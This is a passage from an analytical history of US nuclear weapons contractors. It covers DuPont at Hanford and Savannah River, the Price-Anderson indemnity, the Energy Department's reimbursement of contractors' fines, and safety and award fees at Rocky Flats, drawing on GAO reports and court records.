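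In 1954, Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials again worried about the public reaction and also feared that contamination figures would reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making. They published neither figures nor a warning for many years. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) describes a congressional report, which concluded that the government learned in the late 1940s that radiation releases posed serious health risks but failed to inform bomb factory workers.

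This secrecy weakened the government's financial incentive to prevent harm, because people cannot claim for an injury if they do not know what caused it. The government had promised to pay DuPont's liabilities at Hanford, and it controlled the records that victims would need. It could therefore limit what it paid by keeping quiet as well as by making the plant safer.

In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the Committee concluded that, where scientists had reconstructed the doses, the deliberate releases alone were unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public. The Committee thought the greatest harm might be the distrust that secrecy had caused. But that judgment covers only the experiments, not Hanford's routine wartime emissions, which were about 80 times as large as the Green Run.

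### DuPont at Savannah River

In 1950 the Commission asked DuPont to return and build reactors in South Carolina. The company's president, Crawford Greenewalt, had been its link with the Chicago scientists during the war. He wanted full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation, and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. The Hagley Museum and Library's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* gives the price as cost plus one dollar a year. DuPont had only just received its dollar for Hanford, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

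DuPont's safety record at Savannah River became a national issue in August 1988. Operators were restarting the P reactor, one of three still in use, after a four-month shutdown to deal with earthquake hazards. A DuPont engineer had badly miscalculated the position of the control rods at which the chain reaction should begin. The calculation left out three control rods and ignored the decay of tritium in the core into helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons.

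The operators noticed the discrepancy and told their supervisor, who discussed it with the engineer, but they continued. Power rose to about 90% of the permitted level and then fell as xenon built up. The operators shut the reactor down on August 9.

*Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.* (Peach 1988) gave Congress GAO's account of these events. Reactor staff measure reactivity, or how close a reactor is to sustaining a chain reaction, in units called dollars, and normally add only a few cents' worth at a time. At the P reactor, $4 of reactivity was unaccounted for, and a commercial reactor would have had to shut down at a little over a third of that. Peach concluded that the reactor had never been out of control and the public had been in no danger, but the staff did not know this when they went ahead.

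The Energy Department's local office relied entirely on DuPont's explanation when it approved another start on the same day the reactor shut down. The head of the office's safety branch told GAO that his group had neither the expertise nor the resources to check the explanation. Six days later, the office learned that the missing reactivity was about twice what it had thought. The chairman of the department's outside safety committee heard about the problem from a newspaper reporter. On August 17, the department sent DuPont a strongly worded letter, and DuPont recommended closing the reactor. Peach said the affair raised the question of whether the department or its contractors were really in control.

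The weaknesses also predated the incident. Commercial reactors had to compare predicted and actual reactivity at every start, but Savannah River's operating limits did not require this. The department had concluded in 1986 that those limits fell short of industry standards. It had also recommended deeper training for reactor operators in 1981, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and again in 1986. DuPont had provided some of this training by 1988 but was still developing a program comparable to those at commercial plants.

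### Thirty incidents and who had heard of them

On September 30, 1988, two congressional committees released a 1985 internal memo in which a DuPont supervisor ranked the 30 most significant reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957. The incidents occurred at all five of the plant's reactors. Fuel rods melted in one incident, and a chain reaction nearly went out of control in another, according to the Associated Press story *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant* in the Los Angeles Times.

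The Energy Department first said it had not known about the incidents. A few days later it admitted that DuPont had reported them to the department and, before that, to the Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Physics Today reported that the information had apparently reached only local and regional managers, and that the top officials of the weapons program knew nothing. Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a defense of the plant, adds that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had also received the information. On this evidence, DuPont did not conceal the incidents from its customer, but the agency failed to pass the news upward, and the public heard nothing for as long as 31 years.

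The government had similar failures in its handling of waste. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* describes a critical report by William Lawless, a department engineer at the plant. His superiors declined to make it final, which kept it from routine public release. His former supervisor said DuPont had already adopted several of the report's recommendations.

In the months after the hearing, department officials also suspected that DuPont was not telling them everything about structural problems in the reactors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates*, an internal DuPont memo from April 1988 discussed cracks in a pipe at the L reactor that the company reported to the department only months later.

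In January 1989, a routine test damaged the K reactor's cooling system because a valve was in the wrong position. Peterson (1989) reported in *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* that department investigators mainly blamed DuPont's management and called the accident "symptomatic of systemic problems".

Westinghouse took over Savannah River on April 1, 1989. DuPont had told the Energy Department in 1987 that it would not continue, so the scandal did not drive it out. The department's history gives no reason for the departure. DuPont had little financial reason to stay, since it earned a dollar a year for running aging reactors that drew increasing scrutiny. It had refused a profit in 1942 to protect its reputation, which the plant now threatened.

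### The Hanford lawsuits

Hanford's neighbors learned the scale of the iodine emissions in 1990, when a federal study published its first estimates. Thousands of people then sued the former contractors under the Price-Anderson Act. About 2,500 claims were still pending in 2008, according to the Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* (2008). Most of the important ones concerned thyroid disease.

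After almost 15 years of litigation, the two sides agreed to try a few representative cases, known as bellwethers, hoping the verdicts would help them settle the rest. They chose 12 plaintiffs, six of whom reached trial in April 2005. The jury awarded $227,508 to Steven Stanton and $317,251 to Gloria Wise, both of whom had thyroid cancer. It rejected three other claims and could not agree on the sixth, which a second jury rejected later that year.

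The companies had argued that they shared the government's immunity because they had followed its instructions, and that their emissions had stayed within the levels it allowed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that making plutonium was an abnormally dangerous activity, so the contractors were strictly liable for any illness it caused.

Proving the cause was much harder. Under Washington law, the plaintiffs had to show that they would not have become ill without Hanford's radiation. Studies had linked radiation to thyroid disease only at absorbed doses of at least 100 rads, and none of the six had received that much. The appeals court found errors in the handling of expert evidence and reversed the verdicts against three of the losing plaintiffs. The parties eventually settled the remaining cases, the last in 2015.

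The government paid, because the Energy Department was obliged to reimburse the companies' legal costs and any damages. The department also had the right to direct their defense. DuPont had obtained the protection it asked for in 1943, and that protection still applied six decades later. Strict liability therefore gave the contractors no financial reason to take care, even though the court applied it in full. It could not have done much to influence the government in 1945 either, since the payments came 60 years after the emissions.

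### Whether the missing fee made a difference

The dollar contract probably made Hanford's design safer. DuPont could spend heavily on distance, backup pumps and spare capacity because the government paid for everything and the company gained nothing by economizing. Reimbursement made these precautions affordable, but DuPont's own habits better explain why its engineers asked for them. The company had 140 years of experience with explosives, and it ran the plutonium project from its Explosives Department.

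That culture did little to limit the iodine releases. Groves rejected DuPont's proposed evacuation drill, the Commission rejected General Electric's proposal for longer cooling times, and both companies kept working. Neither had anything to gain from production, so they could have threatened to leave without losing profit, but there is no sign that either did so over safety. Both accepted the government's view of what the emergency required.

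Savannah River is the stronger evidence that removing the fee is not enough. DuPont had full responsibility, was reimbursed for its costs and received no bonus for output, yet its training and operating rules fell behind those of commercial power companies. Those companies earned a profit from running their reactors, but they also had an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could require new rules after Three Mile Island. DuPont answered to a department that owned the reactors, needed the tritium and could not check DuPont's calculations. While its accidents remained unknown outside the plant and a few government offices, concern for its reputation gave DuPont little extra reason to improve.

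## The Price-Anderson indemnity and the reimbursement of fines

DuPont had to bargain for its indemnity in 1942, but the companies that run the weapons plants today receive theirs by law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department must cover what its contractors owe to outsiders after a nuclear accident. In the 1980s the department also chose to pay its contractors' fines under hazardous waste law, while the Defense Department left its contractors to pay their own. Comparing the two groups of contractors gives a rough test of whether reimbursing fines creates moral hazard.

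### Who and what the indemnity covers

According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the Price-Anderson indemnity protects anyone who may be legally liable for a nuclear incident arising from the department's contracts, including subcontractors, suppliers and shippers. A 1957 Senate report gave the example of an airplane that crashes into a reactor because of negligent engine maintenance. The indemnity would protect the airplane company, even though it had no contract with the government.

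The indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or willful misconduct. But the accident must be causally linked to work under a department contract. A company that buys radioactive material from the department and later spills it is not covered, unless the department's contractor packed the material badly before the sale.

The government promises to pay "public liability", which the act defines as legal liability from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation, including the extra costs of states and towns that respond. A nuclear incident can involve injury, illness, death, damage to property or loss of its use. Public liability excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and property at the site that the contractor was using for the contracted work. The department reads these exceptions narrowly, so it would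 still cover liability from sabotage or a terrorist attack.

Liability depends mostly on the injury law of the state where the accident happened. If an accident causes substantial damage outside the site, officials can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The contractor then loses several legal defenses, and victims need not prove that anyone was at fault. They must still prove that the accident caused their injuries, and proving causation was the main obstacle for Hanford's neighbors.

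The act also caps the total liability for one accident, so courts cannot award more than the government has promised to pay. Congress set the cap at $10 billion in 2005 and required the Department of Energy to adjust it for inflation at least every five years. By 2018 it had reached $13.7 billion. The department's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) records another adjustment in November 2023. Consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 2018 and 2023, which would put the present cap above $16 billion.

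Federal agencies normally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The Price-Anderson Act waives that rule, so the department can commit to the full amount in advance, regardless of its budget that year.

The government's promise to pay is much weaker above the cap. Once a court finds that damages may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for full compensation. The act commits Congress to "take whatever action is deemed necessary", but it does not name a sum, and a later Congress could decide to pay less. Under the 2018 cap, an accident that did $20 billion of damage would have left Congress to decide whether to cover the remaining $6.3 billion. Critics of the act have pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which has estimated costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars. After an accident on that scale, victims would depend on Congress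 for most of their compensation. In either case, the contractor would owe them nothing from its own funds.

The indemnity also extended to a much smaller accident far from any weapons plant. In May 2019, a subcontractor of the company running Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally broke open a sealed source of radioactive cesium-137 at the University of Washington. No more than 1.25 curies escaped, but over 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out. The incident led to a claim under the indemnity. Cleanup, reconstruction and other expenses came to about $150 million, which was the total cost, not a court award. The accident fell within the scheme because the subcontractor was doing the department's work. Without the indemnity, the university might have had to pursue a firm that could not pay.

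### From 1957 to 2065

*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) describes two weaknesses in the wartime indemnities. Most promised payment only if funds were available, and each layer of subcontractors had to negotiate its own indemnity. Brown, a lawyer, wrote the history for a group of the department's contractors and shares their view of the law, but the account includes the votes that went against the contractors.

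In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear material and invited private companies to build reactors. Many held back because they feared unlimited liability. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guaranteed money for victims and capped what companies could owe. The act also let the Atomic Energy Commission indemnify its own contractors for up to $500 million per accident.

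That protection was optional for the next three decades. Under the Energy Department's rules, officials routinely granted it only if an accident could do at least $60 million of damage. This troubled New Mexico in the early 1980s, when the department was planning a nuclear waste repository there. The department said it intended to indemnify the operator but could not give up its discretion. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021) uses this episode to argue that a discretionary indemnity leaves the public and the contractor exposed. The group's 11 member companies include Bechtel, Honeywell and Westinghouse.

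In 1988, Congress made the Price-Anderson indemnity mandatory and the only indemnity for nuclear accidents under the Department of Energy's contracts. The department says the new law raised the cap from $500 million to $9.43 billion, while Brown puts the new cap at about $7.3 billion. The larger number is probably a later value, because the same cap applied to commercial reactors and Guttman put theirs at $9.43 billion in 2002. With either figure, the government's maximum exposure rose more than fourteenfold.

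The increase came after very few claims. When the 1988 law passed, the government had paid only about $1.5 million under the contractor indemnity, a hundredth of the cost of the later cesium release. But lawsuits were growing, and in 1989 the department settled with neighbors of its uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, for about $78 million.

In 2005 Congress set the $10 billion cap and extended the department's authority to sign new indemnities until the end of 2025. It has since extended the law to December 31, 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The amendment that extended the law also raised the contractors' cover for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion and dropped the condition that such accidents involve US-owned nuclear material.

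### What reactor owners must pay

Companies that own commercial reactors have to pay for their own liability coverage. Since January 2024, each large reactor has needed $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*, 2023). If the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a common pool. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $165.9 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion.

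Those figures imply about 95 reactors in the pool. If an accident at one of them did $5 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would owe about $47 million per reactor. The owner at fault would owe the same amount per reactor as the others, so the pool also weakens the financial incentive to be careful. However, that owner would lose its reactor and the income from it, and might face higher premiums elsewhere. A weapons contractor contributes nothing, and the government would bear the loss of the plant because it owns it.

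The money the owners have promised may be hard to collect. Guttman cited studies done for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that found utilities could not be expected to afford more than $32 million each in 1996 dollars. At the time of his article, they could have owed $83.9 million per reactor.

### The department's case for full cover

One argument for the indemnity is that nobody sells a substitute. The main American nuclear insurer has repeatedly refused to cover the department's existing sites because of their contamination and history of lawsuits. In the late 1990s, it estimated that any policy would cover at most $200 million, for a premium of $500,000 to $2 million a year. Insuring all 60 main contractors would have cost the department $30 million to $120 million a year, and each policy would have covered only about 2% of the indemnity.

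The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group calculated that 28 years of such premiums would have cost between $840 million and $3.36 billion. The two largest settlements in that time, for Fernald and Rocky Flats, came to about $453 million. This comparison supports self-insurance against ordinary claims but leaves out the catastrophe that the indemnity exists to cover. If an accident had a 1% chance each year of using up a $13.7 billion cap, the average cost would be $137 million a year, more than the highest estimate of the annual premiums. There would still be a 74% chance of no such accident in 30 years, so a good record is weak evidence of what the indemnity is worth.

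The department also argues that capable companies would not bid without indemnity. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an obvious interest in keeping the protection. A lapse in the law between August 1987 and August 1988 provided a partial test, because the department could then offer only a less certain indemnity under Public Law 85-804. It extended five expiring contracts on those terms, but at least one major company refused a project to develop a nuclear power system. Some firms clearly cared how good their protection was, but the lapse does not show how many would have left without any.

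The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group expects that if the large companies did leave, less capable, judgment-proof firms would replace them. Shavell's work on such firms supports part of this argument. The Department of Energy goes further and says that indemnity makes contractors more careful, partly by attracting better ones. But that argument concerns which firms accept the work, and does not show that a given firm takes more care once the government has promised to pay for its accidents.

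Compensation is the strongest part of the case. Victims can claim from a single source of money in one federal court, without having to work out which of many subcontractors was to blame. They may also do better than if federal employees ran the plant, as at an arsenal, because the Federal Tort Claims Act greatly limits what people can recover from the government for its employees' mistakes.

Abolishing the indemnity might not make contractors pay. The Department of Energy points out that it would still reimburse their insurance premiums, and perhaps some of the damages, as a cost of the contract. Congress would have to restrict both forms of payment to put the contractors' own money at risk.

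### The dispute over misconduct

The government can accept all of these arguments without bearing the final cost of deliberate or reckless harm. It could pay the victims in full and then use a right known as subrogation to recover some of the money from the contractor. Keiki Kehoe, who represented several environmental groups, proposed this to Congress in June 1985 for accidents caused by a contractor's negligence.

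The department's position soon shifted. In October 1985, a senior official told a Senate hearing that the department "would not object" to recovering money for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Four months later, it opposed the idea, saying that the terms were "legally imprecise" and that contractors might withdraw. Yet in January 1987 it adopted a rule against reimbursing fines that resulted from "willful misconduct or lack of good faith" by a contractor's senior managers, so it evidently thought it could apply those words to fines.

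Contractors told Congress that courts could not reliably distinguish degrees of negligence. They also warned that lawsuits over fault would destroy the advantage of a single payer. The second objection applies less to subrogation, since victims could receive their money before the government tried to recover it from the contractor.

An amendment to the House bill would have combined civil penalties with subrogation, but it failed in committee on a 21–21 tie in July 1987, and the full House then rejected it by 226 to 193. In March 1988, the Senate set aside a similar proposal by 53 votes to 41, although Senator Dale Bumpers had amended it to limit a contractor's loss to its award fee. Congress instead created civil penalties for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules.

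In 2001 Representative Heather Wilson proposed an even narrower version. It would have applied only to intentional misconduct by an officer, manager or superintendent, and the government could have recovered no more than the contractor's profit from the contract. The House passed bills containing this provision in 2001, 2003 and 2005, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the 2005 law.

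The limits in these proposals weaken the claim that subrogation could have ruined companies, since a firm that risked only its fee or profit would have kept its other assets. The threats to withdraw also deserve some skepticism. In 1987 several contractors said they might stop working for the department if Congress imposed heavy civil penalties. Congress did pass penalties, though it softened them first, and private companies kept running the plants.

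In 2002, Guttman opposed renewing the Price-Anderson Act without examining this gap. He argued that the Energy Department's contractors faced no deterrent against willful misconduct, while other companies in nuclear work faced at least some. Courts had held that reactor owners could have to pay punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, as long as the government did not supply the money. The 1988 law barred such awards where the government would have to pay them. The Defense Department's standard nuclear indemnity also withheld some protection from a contractor whose senior officials had acted in bad faith.

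The contrast with Defense Department contractors is smaller than it appears. The clause that Guttman quoted withholds cover for claims by the government and for damage to the contractor's own property, but not for claims by injured outsiders. His reading of the Energy Department's indemnity is sound, but he considers only liability. A contractor that behaved recklessly could still lose its fee or its contract, and its managers could face prosecution.

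### Who paid the fines

Fines for mishandling hazardous waste do not fall under the Price-Anderson Act. The Energy Department paid them as an ordinary cost of running its plants, although federal purchasing rules generally prohibited this. The rules made exceptions for fines that resulted from following the contract or an official's written instructions, and Congress had allowed the department to add its own exceptions. A department lawyer told GAO that the department would refuse to pay only for conduct worse than gross negligence, such as fraud or theft. The department traced this policy to the Manhattan Project.

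The Defense Department had similar freedom but held its contractors responsible for daily compliance with the waste law. It made an exception if a contractor had reported a problem that only the department could fix and the department had failed to help. Between April 1983 and March 1989, regulators sought penalties from Defense contractors in nine cases and from Energy contractors in six. GAO recorded the following payments:

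| | Defense contractors | Energy contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | 6 | 2 |
| Penalties that regulators sought in those cases | $1,513,000 | $295,000 |
| Paid by the contractors | $888,000 | $0 |
| Paid by the agency | $0 | $295,000 |
| Contractors' legal costs paid by the agency | $0 | $528,639 |
| Cases still open | 3 | 4 |
| Penalties that regulators sought in the open cases | $158,250 | $366,993 |

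The Defense contractors had agreed to pay another $25,000 later, and regulators would waive the remaining $600,000 if the contractors complied with the settlements. One Air Force case accounted for $520,000 of the $888,000 already paid. The Energy Department spent more on its contractors' legal costs than on the settlements, and it planned to pay in the four open cases too.

Both groups had similar violations, such as storing waste improperly, failing to monitor groundwater and keeping poor records of what the waste contained. The next table shows how many inspections found at least one serious violation, meaning one that released hazardous waste or created a serious risk of doing so. It also shows whom regulators acted against from June 1983.

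| Owner of the sites | Sites in March 1989 | Inspections | Inspections with serious violations | Share | Actions against agency only | Actions against contractor only | Actions against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 11 | 180 | 52 | 29% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Army | 24 | 269 | 101 | 38% | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Navy | 6 | 42 | 7 | 17% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All Defense | 41 | 491 | 160 | 33% | 14 | 18 | 1 |
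| Energy | 26 | 318 | 112 | 35% | 19 | 3 | 6 |

### Why the violation rates were so similar

If paying their own fines had made contractors much more careful, Defense sites should have had a clearly lower violation rate than Energy sites. The rates differed by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. If each inspection is treated as independent, the data are consistent with an Energy rate anywhere from about four points below the Defense rate to about nine points above it. The real uncertainty is greater because inspectors returned to the same sites. These figures are evidence against a very large effect, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

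Inspection frequency does not explain the result, since both groups had about 12 inspections per site over the six years. The inspectors' findings are harder to compare. Energy sites handled nuclear materials, which may have made compliance more difficult, so an equal rate of violations could mean that their contractors took more care. But secrecy may have kept inspectors from seeing some problems at those sites. The count also treats an inspection that found one serious violation the same as one that found ten.

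Serious violations turned up in 38% of inspections at Army sites and 17% at Navy sites, even though both services made their contractors pay their own fines. The type of plant, its age or its management must have mattered more than the difference in policy between Defense and Energy.

The strongest reason for caution about the comparison is that the fines were small and rare. Defense contractors had paid $888,000, or about $5,500 for every inspection that found a serious violation, although the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Regulators often acted against the agencies instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not strongly urge its regional offices to pursue contractors until January 1988. For most of the period, a Defense contractor had little reason to expect a fine. The comparison therefore tests a weak deterrent and cannot show how contractors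 would respond to the threat of losing hundreds of millions of dollars after a nuclear accident.

Even when the Energy Department paid their fines, contractors could lose money through their award fees. GAO examined eight award-fee decisions for one Defense and three Energy contractors with repeated violations. In six of them, the agency rated the contractor's environmental work satisfactory or better. The Defense contractor received 91% of the available fee, and the Energy contractors received between 55% and 77%. One contractor earned an "excellent" environmental rating because the agency thought its 20 accomplishments outweighed five weaknesses, including violations it had been charged with. In the other two, the Energy Department withheld a contractor's entire award fee, mainly because of poor environmental performance. The incentives of Defense and Energy contractors therefore differed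 less than the agencies' policies on fines did.

GAO still concluded that contractors had less incentive to obey the law because the Energy Department paid their fines, and it recommended that the department change its policy. The violation rates do not establish this. A better test would compare the same sites before and after regulators began to pursue contractors in 1988, but the published figures combine all six years.

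Whatever effect fines have on the violation rate, the Defense Department's exception has the advantage of placing the cost on the party that could have prevented the violation. The contractor pays the fine if it stored waste carelessly, and the agency pays if the violation resulted from its ignoring a request for new equipment. The contractor also has a reason to report problems early, because a timely warning protects it from the fine. A bill introduced in Congress in June 1989 would have applied much the same rule to federal agencies generally.

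## Rocky Flats under Dow and Rockwell, 1952–1989

Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, near Denver, from 1952 to 1975 under the Atomic Energy Commission's usual terms, which reimbursed its costs and paid a fixed fee. Rockwell International then ran the plant until the end of 1989 and could earn award fees, which reached $10 million in one year. The government indemnified both companies, which were large and had other business to protect. If pay for output was the main danger, Dow should have a better record than Rockwell.

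The plant made warhead parts, which it shipped to another site for assembly, and recovered plutonium from retired weapons and scrap. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988), the plant grew from 20 buildings in 1952 to more than 100. The Commission chose Dow before construction began and had only 22 people in its field office there at the end of 1953. In December 1973 the Commission told Dow it would invite competing offers for the next contract. Rockwell won and took over in July 1975.

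### Two plutonium fires

Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air without a spark, as Dow and the Commission knew from the start. Workers therefore handled the metal in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. But the cabinets' windows were made of Plexiglas, which burns, and the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust air were also flammable.

On the night of September 11, 1957, scraps of plutonium ignited in a glovebox in Building 771. Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. The crew had turned up the ventilation fans to clear the smoke, and the fans drew the flames into the exhaust system. The flames burned the filters, and smoke carrying plutonium escaped through the stack. The firefighters eventually used water, although they feared it might start a chain reaction.

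The plant was under production pressure at the time of the fire. A new bomb design with a hollow core required more machining, which produced more scrap, and the Commission was enlarging the plant to keep up. After the fire, the Commission told the press that it had spread little contamination. People living nearby learned much more only after the second fire.

That fire broke out on May 11, 1969, in Building 776-777, where Dow had moved most of its plutonium manufacturing. The gloveboxes were connected in long lines with few barriers to stop a fire from spreading. They held large amounts of Plexiglas and pressed-wood shielding, and most of the production area had no sprinklers. The fire caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. A Commission official later told Congress that a somewhat larger fire could have broken through the roof and contaminated hundreds of square miles.

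Dow had clear warnings, including the 1957 fire and many smaller ones. But some of the building's weaknesses came from weighing one danger against another, not from haste. Dow had added the shielding to protect workers from radiation, and left out sprinklers because water can help plutonium sustain a chain reaction. A fixed fee gave the company no direct reason to make these judgments badly. The Commission paid for sprinklers and oxygen-free gloveboxes after the 1969 fire, once the danger was obvious.

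The Commission and Dow said that the 1969 fire had not contaminated land outside the plant. Edward Martell, a chemist in Boulder, tested the soil and found plutonium beyond the fence, but most of it had come from thousands of drums of contaminated oil that Dow had stored outdoors on the site. The drums had leaked, and the wind had carried plutonium away with the soil. A study for Colorado's health department in the 1990s identified the drums and the 1957 fire as the main sources of plutonium exposure in the area. The 1969 fire contributed far less.

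Dow's record counts against the idea that award fees created the danger. Dow received no bonus for output, yet it allowed two major fires and a long-running leak. The government owned the buildings and bore the cost of the damage, and Dow kept the contract for six years after the second fire.

### How Rockwell earned its award fees

The Energy Department scored Rockwell in several areas every six months and combined the results into a weighted overall score, which helped to set the award fee. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) reported that Rockwell received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal 1986 through 1988, about 84% of the amount available. According to GAO, a contractor whose work met normal expectations would generally earn 50% under the department's guidelines.

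GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989) gives the scores for the last two of those years:

| Period | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986–March 1987 | 91.3, excellent | 87, very good | 94, excellent |
| April–September 1987 | 92.1, excellent | 87, very good | 87, very good |
| October 1987–March 1988 | 90.8, very good | 80, moderately good | 94, excellent |
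| April–September 1988 | 91.3, excellent | 81, good | Scored with safety |

The department's own safety staff had a much lower opinion of the plant. Starting in June 1986, teams of specialists made three inspections and produced 230 recommendations or concerns, many of which applied to more than one building. Later teams often had to repeat earlier recommendations. By October 1988, Rockwell considered 67 of the 230 closed, but the department had closed none. The headquarters safety staff told GAO that this showed a lack of commitment by Rockwell.

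The inspectors found poorly calibrated radiation instruments and workers handling contaminated items without surgical gloves. Some people responsible for overseeing safety also ran production programs, and others lacked the authority or resources to do the job. Nearly 20 years after the 1969 fire, many buildings still had antiquated fire alarms, and some had sprinklers without earthquake bracing. In February 1988 the department was worried enough to have its own staff keep watch around the clock. In the same half-year, it rated Rockwell "very good" overall and "excellent" on the environment.

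On September 29, 1988, a safety official from headquarters and two employees walked without respirators through a contaminated part of Building 771, where the 1957 fire had started. Waste drums and a tool box had apparently hidden the warning sign. Eight days later, the department ordered the building shut down. It still rated Rockwell's overall performance "excellent" for the six months ending September 30.

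The weights help explain this result, because safety and the environment together counted for 20% to 30% of the score in fiscal 1988. A ten-point fall in that part took only two or three points off the total, which strong marks in other areas could offset. To reach 91.3 in the last period with a safety score of 81, Rockwell needed an average of about 94 to 96 in everything else.

Rockwell could earn $12.5 million in award fees that year. If the department had divided the fee strictly by weight, $2.5 million to $3.8 million would have depended on safety and the environment, and at least $8.8 million on everything else. Rockwell also received awards beyond those based on its overall evaluations.

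The safety marks themselves also stayed high, which the weights cannot explain. GAO found that the department had downplayed significant problems through "questionable classifications and omissions" and had emphasized production. Headquarters did not have to review or approve the awards, so its safety staff could find fault with the plant while local and regional officials kept rewarding the operator. The guidelines let the department withhold the whole fee if performance in any one area was less than minimally acceptable, but it did not do so in those three years.

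Rockwell's share of the available fee fell to 81.5% in fiscal 1987 and 79.7% in fiscal 1988. The three-year total implies that it received more than 90% in 1986. But the department was making more money available, so Rockwell's award rose from about $8.2 million in 1986 to $10 million in 1988, even as its safety scores fell.

### The same fee at six plants

Congress also asked GAO about award fees at other sites, and the next table compares Rocky Flats with five of them. Pantex assembled warheads, Y-12 made uranium parts, and the Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald processed uranium. West Valley was a cleanup project, and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant was a waste repository that had not yet opened. The weight is the share of the score that officials assigned to safety, health and the environment.

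| Site | Weight, 1987 | Share of fee paid, 1987 | Weight, 1988 | Share of fee paid, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernald, Ohio | 50% | 46.5% | 35% | 63.7% |
| Pantex, Texas | 0–10% | 80.0% | 10% | 89.0% |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | 25–30% | 81.5% | 20–30% | 79.7% |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | 0–15% | 70.9% | 10–15% | 84.6% |
| West Valley, New York | 10–15% | 70.7% | 15–20% | 77.0% |
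| Y-12, Tennessee | 25% | 79.1% | 25% | 77.5% |

Safety and the environment carried about as much weight at Rocky Flats as at Y-12, and more than at three of the other sites. Low weights were therefore common across the system, and Rockwell had not obtained especially lenient terms. A zero in the table means only that officials had no separate category for these matters, which they may have considered under another heading, such as management.

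Fernald is the exception. In 1987 the department gave safety and the environment half the weight in the operator's evaluation, rated its environmental work "marginal" in the first half of the year and paid less than half of the available fee. The environmental score then rose from 70 to 86 by the end of 1988. The fee seems to have prompted the improvement, but the evidence is thin. The operator's score in other areas must also have been poor to produce an overall mark of 75.2, and lawsuits and public anger over contamination gave the operator and the department other reasons to improve.

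The ratings are hard to compare because each site used its own labels for scores. A safety score of 85 was "satisfactory" at Y-12 and "good" at the waste repository, while 86 was "excellent" at Fernald. GAO did not independently verify the department's figures.

### The raid and the grand jury

Agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Department of Energy's Rocky Flats plant on June 6, 1989. A grand jury heard evidence for two and a half years. Its report (Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992) accused the department, Rockwell and Rockwell's successor, EG&G, of taking part in a continuing criminal enterprise. A judge released a redacted version in January 1993, and the complete text later became public.

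The jurors concluded that the department could not check what Rockwell told it. Of the about 55 federal employees at the plant in late 1985, only two dealt with safety and the environment, both part-time. When Rockwell wanted to tell a regulator or reporter something, it usually drafted a letter for a federal official, whose office retyped it on government letterhead. In his first week, a new plant manager signed a long application for a waste permit without reading any of it.

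From January 1985 until the raid, the department also refused almost every request from federal and state environmental regulators to inspect the plant, citing national security or the regulators' lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit to burn waste in a new incinerator, but would not let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect the incinerator to check the application. Secrecy meant to protect weapons designs thus also kept regulators from checking Rockwell's claims about its waste.

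Much of the legal dispute concerned mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. In 1983 the department argued that the hazardous waste law did not apply to the plant. A year later it claimed an exemption for mixed waste, and in 1986 it accepted that the law covered some mixed waste. It then argued that leftover material containing plutonium was exempt, until a federal judge ruled against the department in 1990. The plant had by then built up a 40-year inventory of this material.

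Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 found that the department's regional managers told Rockwell to obey the law but did not budget enough money for compliance, even when Rockwell had named specific needs. As with General Electric's request for longer cooling times at Hanford, the contractor asked for something safer and the government would not provide what it required.

After chromic acid escaped into the plant's sewage system, Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto open land. The jurors concluded that it did so to avoid bad publicity, and that it was slow to tell regulators and nearby towns about the spill.

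The report also claims that the department left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses from 1985 to 1989. GAO's figures contradict this for fiscal 1987 and 1988. But officials gave safety and the environment little weight, which is consistent with the jurors' broader point that Rockwell could earn its bonuses most easily by meeting production goals and ignoring environmental law.

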